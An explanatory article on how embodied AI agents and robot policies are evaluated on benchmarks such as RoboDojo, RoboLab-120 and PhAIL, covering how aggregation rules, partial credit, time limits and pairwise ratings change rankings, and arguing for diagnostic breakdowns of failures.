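# Benchmarks as diagnostics: reporting capability trends, failure modes and variance for embodied AI agents

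## How embodied agents are tested

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts through a physical or simulated body. Examples include a robot arm that packs boxes and a program that steers a virtual household robot around a virtual kitchen. Researchers compare these agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, with scoring rules, that every agent attempts under the same conditions. Most benchmark maintainers combine all the results into a single headline score and rank agents by it on a public leaderboard.

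A benchmark for robots needs an environment for them to act in, whereas a benchmark for chatbots can be little more than a file of questions and answers. The survey *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists among the parts of a robot benchmark the objects and their physics, the instructions, recorded demonstrations, the conditions for success, the scoring software and the rules for releasing results. Any of these can change the final score.

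*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for manipulation, the handling of objects by robots. It has 42 simulated tasks and 18 on real robots.

### One task, from instruction to verdict

A task consists of a goal and a rule for deciding whether the agent reached it. In RoboDojo's make_toast task, the goal is given as an English sentence telling the agent to pick up two slices of bread, put them in the toaster and press the lever down.

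The scene is the surroundings where the agent tries to do this. For make_toast it contains a table, a toaster, a basket with several slices of bread in it, and two robot arms whose bases stand 0.6 metres apart. One camera looks down from head position, and there is another on each wrist. Scenes matter as much as instructions. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot told to retrieve a mug. The robot needs only one grasp if the mug is in front of it, but if the mug is in a closed cabinet somewhere in a large kitchen, the robot has to guess where mugs are kept, open doors and look.

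Before each attempt, the simulator sets up a layout, which is an arrangement of objects, robot and lighting. A random seed, the number that starts the simulator's random draws, determines the layout, so two agents can be tested on the same one. RoboDojo tests every simulated task on 50 layouts. For make_toast, 25 of them are plain. The other 25 vary the background, the lighting and the objects themselves, and may add up to 25 irrelevant items to the table. Agents learn make_toast from recorded demonstrations that all show the plain version, so the varied layouts test whether they can still make toast when the scene differs from those demonstrations.

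One attempt from one layout is an episode (robotics papers also say rollout or trial). It runs as a loop:

1. The test software clears whatever the agent remembers from the previous episode.
2. The simulator sends the agent the current camera images, the positions of the arms and the instruction.
3. The agent replies with a short run of movements, and the simulator carries them out.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the agent succeeds or runs out of time.

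An agent runs out of time when it reaches the step limit. Chen and colleagues set this limit from the demonstrations. They take the number of steps within which 90% of the recorded attempts at the task finished and multiply it by 1.2, or by 1.5 for short tasks whose demonstrations came from a script. If 90% of the make_toast demonstrations finished within 600 steps (24 seconds at 25 steps a second), the agent would get 720 steps, or just under 29 seconds. BEHAVIOR, a household challenge from Stanford, is more generous and by default allows twice the average time that humans took. A correct but slow agent can therefore fail under the first limit and pass under the second.

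In simulation, a program can then apply the success rule, because the simulator tracks the position of every object. RoboDojo records whether each episode succeeded and gives it a score from 0 to 100, with partial credit for progress. The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed. Tasks with several stages give credit along the way, but some tasks give no partial credit. In general_pickup, where the agent must lift a named object, raising it 10 centimetres earns 100 and anything less earns 0.

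Yang and colleagues propose a simple form of partial credit, the share of sub-tasks completed. If make_toast is split into three sub-tasks, one for each of the two slices and one for the lever, an agent that loads both slices but never touches the lever would earn two thirds of the credit and still fail the task. They call this share "task success" and use "completion rate" for what most papers call the success rate, so "success" can refer to different quantities in different papers.

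In September 2026, even the four strongest robot policies on RoboDojo's public leaderboard each averaged only 4.5 to 12.7 points out of 100 on the make_toast task.

### From episodes to a leaderboard

RoboDojo sorts its 42 simulated tasks into five capability groups.

| Group | Tasks | What the tasks demand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | Doing a known task in changed surroundings | Making toast on a cluttered table |
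| Memory | 6 | Acting on something no longer in view | Picking from a conveyor the object that matches one seen earlier |
| Long-horizon | 8 | Finishing a chain of dependent steps | Sorting objects into three baskets by category |
| Precision | 8 | Accurate, steady movement | Inserting tubes into a narrow rack |
| Open | 8 | New goals built from familiar skills | Lifting whichever object the instruction names |

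Chen and colleagues supply no demonstrations for the tasks in the Open group, so an agent that has only learned to copy demonstrations has nothing to copy there. They supply 100 demonstrations for each of the 34 tasks in the other four groups.

To get from episodes to a headline score, the benchmark averages three times. It averages the 50 episodes of each task, then the tasks within each group, and then the five groups:

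overall score = (Generalization + Memory + Long-horizon + Precision + Open) / 5

Chen and colleagues chose this rule so that large groups would not dominate the total, though it also makes one Memory task count twice as much as one Generalization task. They compute the overall success rate the same way. To check that the tasks are feasible, three expert operators steered the simulated arms with virtual-reality controllers under the same step limits. They succeeded 76% of the time overall.

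For the official leaderboard, the maintainers evaluate each submission on their own system over three simulated runs and report the mean and the spread. They also test it on hidden layouts and reject it if its success rate there differs significantly from its rate on the published ones, since that suggests someone tuned the agent to the public test. The team behind the agent must also release its code and trained model. Entries without this release go on a separate, unverified list.

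### Two kinds of system

Every system that Chen and colleagues ranked in July 2026 was a robot policy trained on demonstrations. In robotics, a policy is whatever turns observations into actions. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction and output motor commands. Developers train a VLA on large collections of robot recordings, and RoboDojo entrants then usually train it further on the benchmark's own demonstrations. A close relative, the world action model (WAM), also learns to predict what the scene will look like next. In an episode of make_toast, a VLA works by something like trained reflex, repeatedly taking in images and outputting a fraction of a second or so of arm movement.

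The other kind of system is a general-purpose language model that controls the robot through a harness, the software that determines what information reaches the model and how its replies become motion. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one harness in detail in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, where they test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on all 42 simulated tasks with no robot training for the purpose. At each turn the model receives the three camera images, the position, tilt and grip of both hands as 14 numbers, and the number of steps remaining. It must reply with a single command, such as moving the right hand to a given point in metres and closing the gripper. Software with no learned component checks that the arm can reach the point, plans a path and executes it. The next message to the model includes the hand's final distance from the target. Each episode is subject to a limit of 100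 turns as well as the benchmark's step limit, and the model may give up early.

The two kinds of system therefore attempt the same tasks with different information. The VLA has seen 100 demonstrations of making toast. The language model has seen none, but Zhang and colleagues give it a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the VLAs on the leaderboard did not get. A language model's result also depends on the harness, so the same model can do well with one harness and badly with another.

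By November 2026 general language models led several robot benchmarks. In early December they held the top two places on the leaderboard for RoboLab-120, NVIDIA's set of 120 simulated tasks, with success rates of 86.0% and 57.1%. The best VLA reached 49.2%. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026) describes the leading entry, Apple's AMP1. AMP1 also won most comparisons on CaP-Gym, a collection of three other simulated suites, but lost narrowly to systems that had been trained on the tasks.

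AMP1 also performed well on a physical robot arm, succeeding in 104 of 108 trials, against 49 for a leading WAM and 30 for a leading VLA. Part of that margin came from the harness, which let AMP1 restart the arm after a controller error, while the same error ended a trial for the other two. Without that ability, AMP1 still succeeded in 94 trials. However, it was slow, averaging 280 seconds per successful trial, 211 of them spent waiting for the model to respond.

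Results on RoboDojo itself are more mixed. GPT-6 Astra ranked above all 40 public policies on the leaderboard as of 10 September, but two other language models succeeded in fewer than 2% of episodes in the same harness. By 6 November the best leaderboard entry, Q0-Preview, had reached 68.9%. AMP1 scored 26.4% on first attempts and passed Q0-Preview only after practising each task and keeping notes, which raised its score to 84.1%. Robots more complicated than a pair of arms are even harder to control. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its frontier models could not control humanoid robots without a pretrained policy underneath, although newer models were getting better at controlling simpler machines directly.

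### Simulated and physical tests

RoboDojo's 18 physical tasks run on three models of two-armed robot, with six tasks on each. Every agent gets ten trials per task. Before each trial, a person moves the objects by hand until the live camera picture lines up with a transparent image of the intended arrangement, which takes about 14 seconds with five objects. Three graders then score the video without knowing which agent they are watching. The physical tasks differ from the simulated ones. In the physical task closest to the simulated make_toast, the robot must load two slices into a toaster and then set two small bowls on a plate.

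Benchmark designers use both simulation and physical robots because each makes up for weaknesses in the other. Simulation is fast, repeatable and safe. Using eight graphics cards, with a VLA in control, Chen and colleagues ran 1.64 million steps in just over seven hours, equivalent to about 18 hours of continuous robot motion, with no need to reset objects by hand. Their physical suite takes 3.4 hours for only 180 trials. Physical testing can also break equipment: Zhang and colleagues stopped testing GPT-6 Astra on real robots after its movements damaged hardware. Simulators, however, only approximate friction, camera noise, motor delays and how a slice of bread deforms when gripped, and an agent can do well in simulation by relying on errors in the approximation. Agreement between the two settings varies. NVIDIA reports that agents rank similarly on the simulated RoboLab-120 and the physical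 RoboArena, whereas Chen and colleagues found only partial agreement between the simulated and physical halves of RoboDojo. That mismatch is hard to interpret because the tasks differ as well as the physics.

These tests produce a lot of information, but most of it is lost when the results are averaged. Two agents could both score 12 on make_toast for different reasons. One grasps the bread reliably but runs out of steps before it reaches the lever. The other finishes the job on a few plain tables but does nothing useful when there is clutter. Their engineers would need to fix different things, and the score alone wouldn't show what those are. Lai and colleagues argue that the central question for the field is now whether a benchmark can expose the specific reasons a system fails.

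## What a headline score adds up

A headline score is nearly always a weighted sum of episode results, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The weights in an average are easy to overlook because every episode, every task or every group of tasks counts equally. Choosing which of these to weight equally determines how much each episode counts, and that choice alone can decide which agent comes first.

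### Episodes, tasks and groups

The plainest rule pools all episodes into one success rate, so a task with 100 episodes counts four times as much as a task with 25. Designers who don't want that compute a success rate for each task and then average over the tasks:

task average = (rate on task 1 + rate on task 2 + ... + rate on task K) / K

Averaging the task success rates equally and pooling all trials give the same score when every task has the same number of trials. Ember-0, a physical benchmark from the robot infrastructure company XDOF, has 16 tasks with 30 trials each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese press report, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 41.2%, the equal-weight average of the 16 task rates. Pooling the 480 trials would produce the same figure.

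When task or episode counts are unequal, the averaging rules give different scores. In their tests of AMP1, Bagherieh and colleagues ran 700 episodes on seven robosuite tasks and 50 on two household tasks from BEHAVIOR. For comparison, they quote the success rates of control programs written by human experts, which were 82.6% on robosuite and 54% on the household tasks. They sensibly report the two suites separately. Combining the same results for the human programs into one score, with those episode counts, gives 80.7% if the episodes are pooled, 76.2% if the nine tasks are averaged, and 68.3% if the two suites are averaged.

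RoboDojo averages over its five groups, so one of the six Memory tasks carries 1/30 of the total and one of the 12 Generalization tasks carries 1/60. Tasks in the other three groups carry 1/40 each. A plain task average would give all 42 tasks the same 1/42. Two invented agents are enough to see the effect (all figures are success rates in per cent):

| | Generalization | Memory | Each of the other three groups | RoboDojo's rule | Plain task average |
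|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30.0 | 34.3 |
| Agent B | 20 | 50 | 30 | 32.0 | 30.0 |

B wins under RoboDojo's rule and A wins under the plain average, and neither result is clearly a mistake. Someone who considers memory and generalization equally important should prefer RoboDojo's rule, while someone who sees the 42 tasks as a sample of the work a robot will have to do should prefer the plain average. But the group rule is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on where the designers drew the group boundaries. If Chen and colleagues had split their eight Precision tasks into two groups of four, precise movement would have risen from 20% of the total to 33% with no new tasks.

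The mix of episodes within a task also weights its score. Half of the episodes in each Generalization task use the plain layouts and half use the varied ones, so an agent that always succeeds on plain layouts and always fails on varied ones scores 50%. A different split would give the same agent a different score.

The most drastic way to reweight a benchmark is to drop tasks from it. AMP1's 85.6% on RoboLab-120 covers all 120 tasks. Bagherieh and colleagues traced 121 of its 173 failures to the benchmark itself: either a standard gripper couldn't handle the object's shape or weight, or the checking program rejected a result that satisfied the instruction. On the 95 tasks without such faults, AMP1 succeeded in 914 of 950 episodes, or 96.2%. That is probably the better estimate of what the system can do, but the team that built the system also decided which failures to attribute to the benchmark,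 and a fair comparison would need every other entrant's score on the same 95 tasks. Dropping tasks can also reorder a leaderboard. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a post on the robotics blog itcanthink, the VLA π0.5 was once second on RoboLab-120 overall, but the world action model DreamZero was second when only the complex tasks counted.

### Credit for part of a task

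All of these rules treat an episode as a success or a failure. On hard tasks that leaves little to compare, since most agents score zero or close to it. ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household chores from 2020, therefore published a second number beside task success:

goal-condition success = goal conditions met at the end of the episode / goal conditions required

For the instruction to put a hot slice of potato on the counter, ALFRED checks four conditions: there is a potato slice, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the slice on the counter is the hot one. An agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter meets two of the four and scores 0.5.

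Equal shares are again a choice of weights. Cutting the potato and heating it earn the same credit even if one is far harder than the other. The score also depends on how finely the designer divides a chore, because a stage with three conditions counts three times as much as a stage with one. The largest effect is on how partial work compares with finished work. An agent that completes half of its episodes and does nothing in the rest has a success rate of 50% and a goal-condition score of 50%, while an agent that always meets three conditions out of four has a success rate of 0% and a goal-condition score of 75%.

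Stanford's BEHAVIOR *Challenge Leaderboard* now ranks entrants in its household challenge by Q-score, a form of partial credit that measures the fraction of a task's sub-goals the agent completed. If a goal can be met in several ways, the scoring software uses the one the agent came closest to completing. The organisers argue that this gives a smoother and more reliable comparison than the binary success rate, and they have a point when success rates are this low. On the public validation set, the top entry finished 11.2% of its episodes and had a Q-score of 26.05%. Finished episodes account for 11.2 points of that score, so more than half of it came from tasks the robot didn't finish. Those points are useful to a developer tracking progress, but someone choosing a robot to tidy a kitchen might want to exclude them.

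### Credit for efficiency

Robots that have to move around raise a different difficulty, since an agent can reach the goal by wandering until it bumps into it. In 2018 a group of navigation researchers led by Peter Anderson recommended a measure called success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) × sum over episodes of S × L / max(P, L)

Here N is the number of episodes, S is 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 if it didn't, L is the length of the shortest possible path and P is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that reaches the goal by the shortest path scores 1, and one that walks 20 metres to reach a goal 10 metres away scores 0.5. The denominator is the larger of P and L, so no episode can score more than 1.

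Success weighted by path length (SPL) trades reliability against efficiency at a fixed rate. An agent that always arrives but walks twice the necessary distance scores 0.5, and so does one that takes the shortest path half the time and gets lost the other half. Most people who needed something fetched would prefer one of these agents to the other. SPL also measures efficiency only by distance, so an agent that stood still for three minutes before each move would lose no points. This matters now that language models control robots, because the robot spends much of each episode waiting for a reply.

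### Ratings from head-to-head comparisons

On physical robots, it is difficult to give every agent the same tasks from the same layouts, especially when testing is spread over many laboratories. *RoboArena* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing policies in pairs instead of giving them absolute scores. An evaluator picks a scene and an instruction, runs two policies one after the other without knowing which is which, and records which did better. Conditions have to match only within each pair. The benchmark's software combines many of these judgments, from dozens of evaluators, into a single ranking.

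The ratings are of the Elo type, familiar from chess. In the standard form, the difference between two ratings fixes the odds that one agent beats the other:

odds that A beats B = 10^((rating of A − rating of B) / 400)

A 100-point gap means odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance that A wins, and a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. The software fits the ratings so that their predicted odds match the recorded verdicts as closely as possible. Odds can also serve as a unit of progress. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the Robot Intelligence Index expresses a policy's strength as its odds of beating π0, an older VLA.

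The difference between two ratings does not show how well either policy performs. Suppose evaluators judge only by success and ignore draws, and the two policies' episodes are independent. If A succeeds 10% of the time and B 5%, then A alone succeeds in 9.5% of comparisons (0.10 × 0.95) and B alone in 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). The odds are 2.1 to 1, which is a gap of about 130 points. If A instead succeeds 95% of the time and B 90%, A alone still succeeds in 9.5% of comparisons and B alone in 4.5%, so the gap is the same, even though the first pair of policies is nearly useless and the second is nearly ready for work.

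Pairwise ratings also have weights, which depend on how often evaluators happen to choose each task. Suppose policy A wins 70% of its comparisons with policy B on picking things up, while B wins 80% on pouring. If evaluators choose picking 60% of the time, each policy wins half of the comparisons overall and the two get equal ratings. If they choose picking 75% of the time, A wins 57.5% and leads by about 50 points, though neither policy has changed.

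The choice of pairings can also cause problems. RoboArena relies on volunteer teams to evaluate policies, and itcanthink reports that some of them often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. The maintainers have since added a leaderboard marker for policies with few comparisons, and one of the policies competing for first place had it at the time of that post.

The method still has an advantage over a fixed suite. Evaluators can keep adding new kitchens, objects and instructions, so developers have no fixed set of tasks to tune for. However, a rating then summarises a mixture of tasks that nobody wrote down in advance.

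### One data set, three winners

The choice among these rules matters more if they often disagree. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested whether they do by running four policies on a real robot and scoring the same recordings in several ways.

The task was to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another with a single Franka arm. Arkhangelskiy, of Positronic Robotics, used four publicly available policies: Physical Intelligence's π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, Hugging Face's SmolVLA and the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT). Each received further training on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of recordings, with its developers' default settings. A scheduler randomly chose which policy ran next, and the operator did not know which one it was. Of the 995 episodes analyzed, the policies produced 599, and people steering the same arm by remote control produced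 the other 396 as a reference.

An episode in PhAIL contains many placements, and each one is timed from the previous successful placement. For each policy, Arkhangelskiy plots a time-to-success curve, F(t), which gives the share of placements finished within t seconds. If F(30) is 0.47, the policy finishes 47% of its placements within 30 seconds.

Some placements never finish. An object may fall where the arm can't reach it or still be lying on the table when the episode ends, or the robot may trigger a safety stop. Leaving these out would make a clumsy policy look better than it is, so Arkhangelskiy records their time as infinity. They stay in the total, so the curve levels off below 100%, and the remaining gap is the share of hard failures. A placement still under way when the episode ends might have succeeded a few seconds later. For these, Arkhangelskiy uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator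 from medical statistics, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. Such a placement counts as unfinished until the episode ends and then drops out of the calculation.

Once the curve exists, the familiar scores are ways of reading a number off it:

- **Success within a time limit** is the height of the curve at that limit, for instance F(30).
- **Capped mean time** (in the paper, restricted mean survival time) is the average time per placement, with anything slower than a cap of 240 seconds, hard failures included, counted as 240. On the graph it is the area above the curve up to the cap, ∫ (1 − F(t)) dt from 0 to 240.
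- **Human-relative throughput** is the human operators' capped mean time divided by the policy's. Arkhangelskiy computes it separately for each object and then averages over the four objects.
- **Chance of beating the human** is the probability that a randomly chosen placement by the policy is faster than a randomly chosen one by the human operators.

The three strongest policies came out as follows, with the leader in each column in bold.

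| Policy | Success within 30 s | Capped mean time | Human-relative throughput | Chance of beating the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 47% | 77.7 s | **13.8%** | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | **51%** | **77.2 s** | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| ACT | 44% | 100.9 s | 10.5% | **13.4%** |

Four reasonable scores rank three different policies first. SmolVLA was clearly last, with a capped mean time of 165.8 seconds. The human operators averaged 10.5 seconds, about seven times faster than the best policy.

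The rankings differ for two separate reasons. π0.5 and GR00T are only half a second apart on capped mean time, and none of Arkhangelskiy's statistical tests distinguished them. They swap places because human-relative throughput weights each object equally while the overall mean time pools the placements, which is the same difference as between a task average and an episode average.

ACT is another matter. The tests did separate it from both π0.5 and GR00T, and yet it can be placed first or third. ACT has more very quick placements than the other two but does worse over the full four minutes, so its curve starts above theirs and ends below. In other words, the curves cross. (ACT's first place in the last column is the shakiest entry in the table, as its 95% confidence interval overlaps slightly with that of π0.5.)

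### Why crossing curves have no single winner

If one policy's curve lies above another's at every time, that policy has always finished a larger share of its placements, so any score that gives no credit for being slower or failing more often must rank it at least as high. If the curves cross, such scores can rank the policies differently. Even plain success rate is higher for the policy with the early lead at any time limit before the crossing, and higher for the other policy at any limit after it.

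The other scores are weighted averages over the curve, and the weights settle the matter. Capped mean time gives every second up to 240 the same weight, so what happens in the third minute counts as much as what happens in the first. The chance of beating the human can be written as

∫ F(t) × h(t) dt

where h(t) describes how often the human operators finish at time t. Humans finish quickly, so almost all the weight falls on the first seconds, and that is where ACT is strong. Had the human operators been as slow as the robots, the weight would have spread out over the curve and the score would have ranked the policies much as capped mean time does.

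Changing a time limit or cap can reverse the ranking of two policies, as an invented example shows. Policy A finishes half of its placements in exactly 10 seconds and ruins the other half. Policy B takes 60 seconds over each placement and ruins one in ten. With a 30-second limit, A has a success rate of 50% and B has 0%. With a two-minute limit, A still has 50% but B has 90%. Capped mean time, which counts each failure as taking the full cap, also depends on the cap. With a cap of 120 seconds, A averages 65 seconds (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 120) and B averages 66. With a cap of 240 seconds, A averages 125 and B averages 78. The cap is in effect the penalty for a hard failure, in seconds, and someone has to set it. A factory where a dropped part stops the line would set it high, and a warehouse where a worker clears the floor once an hour might not.

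Some popular scores are worse than this. Mean time between failures is the capped mean time divided by the share of placements that fail, so if two robots fail equally often, the slower one scores better. Another common score, mean time over successful trials, leaves out the failures. In the physical trials of Bagherieh and colleagues, AMP1 had the highest success rate, 96.3%, but the worst mean time over successful trials, at 280 seconds against 62 for π0.5 and 44 for FLUX 3 Action, the rival world action model. Part of that gap is there because AMP1's average includes nine successes at pushing cubes into a row with a spatula, which took about ten minutes each, while the other two systems never completed that task. The rest is there because AMP1 is slower. All three systems succeeded every time at putting a cube and a banana in a bowl, but AMP1 took 182 seconds and π0.5 took 26.

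Arkhangelskiy recommends human-relative throughput as the default headline figure because it accounts for both speed and failures, but says reports should be open about the score being a choice. The ranking of the four policies deserves little weight because it comes from one arm, one kind of job and default training recipes, and Arkhangelskiy calls it illustrative. The argument about crossing curves doesn't depend on those details and holds for any task with a clear moment of success.

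### Checking a score against its parts

Knowing the rules that could have produced a headline score makes it easier to check the score against the detailed results. In an invented example, a developer reports 97% over 120 trials on a physical robot, and the detailed results include 20 trials of capping a pen, 60% of which succeeded.

A success rate of 60% on 20 trials means eight failures. Even if the robot succeeded in all of the other 100 trials, it would have 112 successes out of 120, or 93.3%, so 97% can't be the share of trials that succeeded.

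The 97% could be a task average, but if the 120 trials were six tasks of 20 trials each, that average would also be at most 93.3%. Pen-capping would have less weight with more tasks. However, the average would round to 97% only if there were at least twelve tasks and every task except pen-capping had a perfect score. With twelve tasks, the other eleven would have about nine trials each.

Partial credit is the likelier explanation. RoboDojo's graders, for instance, give marks on physical trials for the steps completed as well as for the final result. Under a rule like that, a score of 97% would require the eight failed pen-capping trials to earn about 55% of full marks on average, assuming everything else was perfect. A robot that picked up the pen and the cap but failed to fit them together could earn that much. In that case the 97% is an average score and isn't comparable to a figure like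 AMP1's 96.3%, which counts only completed trials. The comparable figure would be 93.3% or lower.

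## The case for diagnostic reports and the case for one number

A benchmark's designers could publish every weight behind a headline score and still leave readers unable to tell why an agent failed. Many researchers therefore want a breakdown as well, with separate scores for separate skills and counts of the ways in which episodes go wrong. Their argument rests on four claims:

1. Different failures need different remedies.
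2. Very different agents can share one total.
3. Evaluators can measure the finer information reliably at a bearable cost.
4. Somebody acts on it.

All four have to hold. If every failure had the same cure, or if nobody read the breakdown, a total would do.

In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) complained that evaluations relied on a final success rate, which made it hard to pinpoint which ability a language model lacked. Lim, Sun and colleagues (2026) built the household benchmark in *PRISM* to address the same problem. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) made the same argument about physical robots in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, as did Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) about AI in general in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*. Recent surveys support this argument. In *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues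 (2026) reviewed 64 benchmarks and found only five that explicitly test whether an agent anticipates the effects of its actions, and three that test whether it checks the outcome.

### Different failures need different remedies

Li and colleagues tested 18 language models separately on four jobs involved in controlling a robot: turning the instruction into a precise goal, dividing the goal into subgoals, choosing a sequence of actions, and predicting what each action will change. They found different kinds of mistakes. Given the task "drinking water", a model might misread the goal and include an open freezer in it. In other cases the model left out a step, such as opening a closed container before taking something from it. A program that checks whether each action is possible would catch the missing step but not the misread goal.

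In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested many versions of the harness that connects GPT-6 Astra to RoboDojo's simulated arms. With their best version, the model still scored below 50 on 21 of the 42 tasks, each tried once. They watched those episodes and found plans that didn't suit the arm in eight tasks, collisions in six, slipping grasps in six, and an apparent fault in the task description or the scoring in five. (Some tasks had more than one problem.) They suggest very different remedies for these problems, such as telling the model what the arm can't do when it plans badly, and adding collision checks based on accurate 3D shapes when it knocks things over. Better grasping wouldn't help with one screw-fastening task, where the screws went in but the score stayed low, perhaps because the model couldn't tell what tolerance the scorer required.

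This reasoning suits systems made of separable parts. A VLA is a single network, so its developers have no memory module or planner to replace. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (AEI Team, 2026) contrasts such monolithic policies with agents that perceive, plan, act and reflect in distinguishable steps.

Developers can still change how they train a single network, and a breakdown helps them see what the change did. Spatial Forcing, an entrant on RoboDojo, is a version of π0.5 with training that emphasises the 3D layout of the scene. Chen and colleagues report that it scored 17.3 on Precision tasks against 12.4 for π0.5, and 7.0 against 5.8 on the varied Generalization layouts. On the plain layouts the scores were almost equal, at 21.3 and 20.9. This only partly answers the objection, because knowing how an end-to-end network fails narrows the search for a remedy without identifying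 one.

### Very different agents can share one total

Real examples of agents with equal averages and different strengths are more useful than invented ones. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of deciding how long the robot should move before the model sees the scene again. One caps every motion at 20 control steps, about 0.8 seconds. The other lets the model choose a length between 3 and 32 steps each time.

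| Setting | Generalization | Precision | Long-horizon | Memory | Open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 20-step cap | 42.5 | 25.0 | 24.7 | 49.6 | 48.1 | 38.0 |
| Model-chosen length | 40.4 | 14.4 | 32.5 | 60.4 | 41.6 | 37.9 |
| Difference | +2.1 | +10.6 | −7.8 | −10.8 | +6.5 | +0.1 |

The totals are nearly identical, but the Precision and Memory scores differ by more than ten points in opposite directions. A plausible explanation is that frequent looks help when the robot has to slide tubes into a rack, while longer motions use fewer of the 100 decisions the model had per episode.

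PRISM also has two models with nearly equal totals but different strengths. Its 300 tasks fall into three tiers: explicit instructions, vague remarks such as "I'm tired" that the agent must interpret, and long chores involving at least three objects. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 218 tasks and Gemini 3 Flash 217. Haiku completed more of the explicit instructions (98 to 91, out of 120) and fewer of the long chores (58 to 67, out of 90).

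Kress-Gazit and colleagues found the same thing on a physical robot that had to put an energy bar on a wooden tray. Policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and policy B in 14. In six of its seven failures, A failed to grasp the bar or dropped it early. B picked the bar up in all 20 trials, and in each of its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar in the wrong place.

### Could the gaps be noise?

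Wang and colleagues ran each setting only once, on a reduced set of 111 episodes. They used four layouts for each of the 23 tasks whose results varied most and one layout for each of the other 19. According to their task list, the Precision score is based on 20 episodes and the Memory score on 21. One extra success on a four-layout Precision task adds about three points to that score, so three or four lucky episodes could account for the whole gap.

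They also estimated the noise in the total by resampling eight earlier rounds of tests. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical swing from run to run, came to 2.6 points. That allows a rough calculation for the groups. The total is the average of five group scores, and if the groups are equally noisy and vary independently, each one has a standard deviation of

2.6 × √5 ≈ 5.8 points,

and the difference between two settings in one group has a standard deviation of

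5.8 × √2 ≈ 8.2 points.

The Precision and Memory gaps are therefore about 1.3 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in a given group about one time in five, and in at least one of the five groups about two times in three.

This may overstate the noise, because both settings faced the same layouts, and a hard layout lowers both scores without affecting the difference. When Wang and colleagues compared low and medium reasoning effort over eight rounds, the totals had a correlation of 0.84. If the group scores under the two motion settings were as strongly correlated, the standard deviation of a difference would shrink to 3.3 points, and the two large gaps would be hard to attribute to chance. But one Memory task, in which the robot swaps two T-shaped blocks, showed no such correlation. Each effort level succeeded in four of the eight rounds, and their results differed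 in four rounds, as often as two independent coin flips would on average.

The videos are also inconclusive. In the 42 episodes that Wang and colleagues had reviewed for each setting, the gripper closed on nothing 47 times under the fixed cap and 45 times with model-chosen lengths, and the robot failed at a fine placement 20 and 22 times, respectively. These counts are surprisingly similar if one setting is much better at precise work. The gaps in the table may be real, but one run per setting isn't enough to establish that.

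The energy-bar result is better supported, even with only 20 trials per policy. If both policies were equally likely to fumble the bar, all six fumbles would fall on the same policy only about one time in 50. This estimate treats the trials as independent, which they weren't quite, since each policy had two attempts at each of ten layouts. The success rates of 13 and 14 out of 20 are indistinguishable, but the failures clearly differ. Splitting results into smaller groups leaves fewer episodes in each, but it can also isolate a difference that the total dilutes.

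### What reliable detail costs

A fair objection to sub-scores is that each rests on a small sample. Evaluators can run more episodes, but measuring each of five equally noisy group scores as precisely as the original total takes about five times as many.

RoboDojo's own protocol goes well beyond that, with 2,100 episodes, including 400 for the Precision group and 300 for the Memory group. Even if every episode were a coin flip, the difference between two settings would have a standard deviation of 3.5 points on Precision and 4.1 on Memory, so a true gap of ten points would stand out. But Wang and colleagues estimate that one episode with the fixed cap costs $4.94 or more, because the model rereads the whole history at every decision. At that price, the short set costs about $550 per setting and the full protocol about $10,400. The extra episodes are much cheaper for a VLA running on a laboratory's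 own graphics cards.

Evaluation on physical robots is slower still, and the case for a single number is strongest here. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, another post on the blog itcanthink, favours tournament-style ratings like RoboArena's because they minimise the number of expensive trials. Fifty comparisons may be enough for one usable ranking, but they won't be enough for a separate ranking on each of five skills.

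Diagnosis also takes work, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody has to label each test item with the features that might matter, and choosing those features takes time and expertise. They would weigh that effort against the consequences of a failure, which seems right. A warehouse robot that sometimes drops a towel doesn't justify as much scrutiny as one that hands people hot drinks.

Some of this labour takes little extra work because the evaluator is already present. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend filling in a short form of yes-or-no questions during each physical trial. In their pancake task, the form asked whether each arm had picked up its spatula, whether the robot had flipped the pancake and whether it had lifted the pancake. One policy served the pancake in only 4 of 23 trials, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, and its failures began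 at the lift.

Software can take over more of the work. Wang and colleagues had a separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, review the videos and action logs and tie each counted event to particular frames, with a second pass to check the counts. But the labour objection still applies. Lai and colleagues conclude from their survey that automation often moves the work of a benchmark into validation and auditing, and the reliability of an automatic count of dropped objects depends on those checks.

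### Who acts on a breakdown

Developers have the clearest use for the details. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compare descriptions of failure to a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust a network during training, because such descriptions show researchers what needs work. The 20-step cap, for example, came about after Wang and colleagues noticed in the videos that the motion planner sometimes swung the arm wildly.

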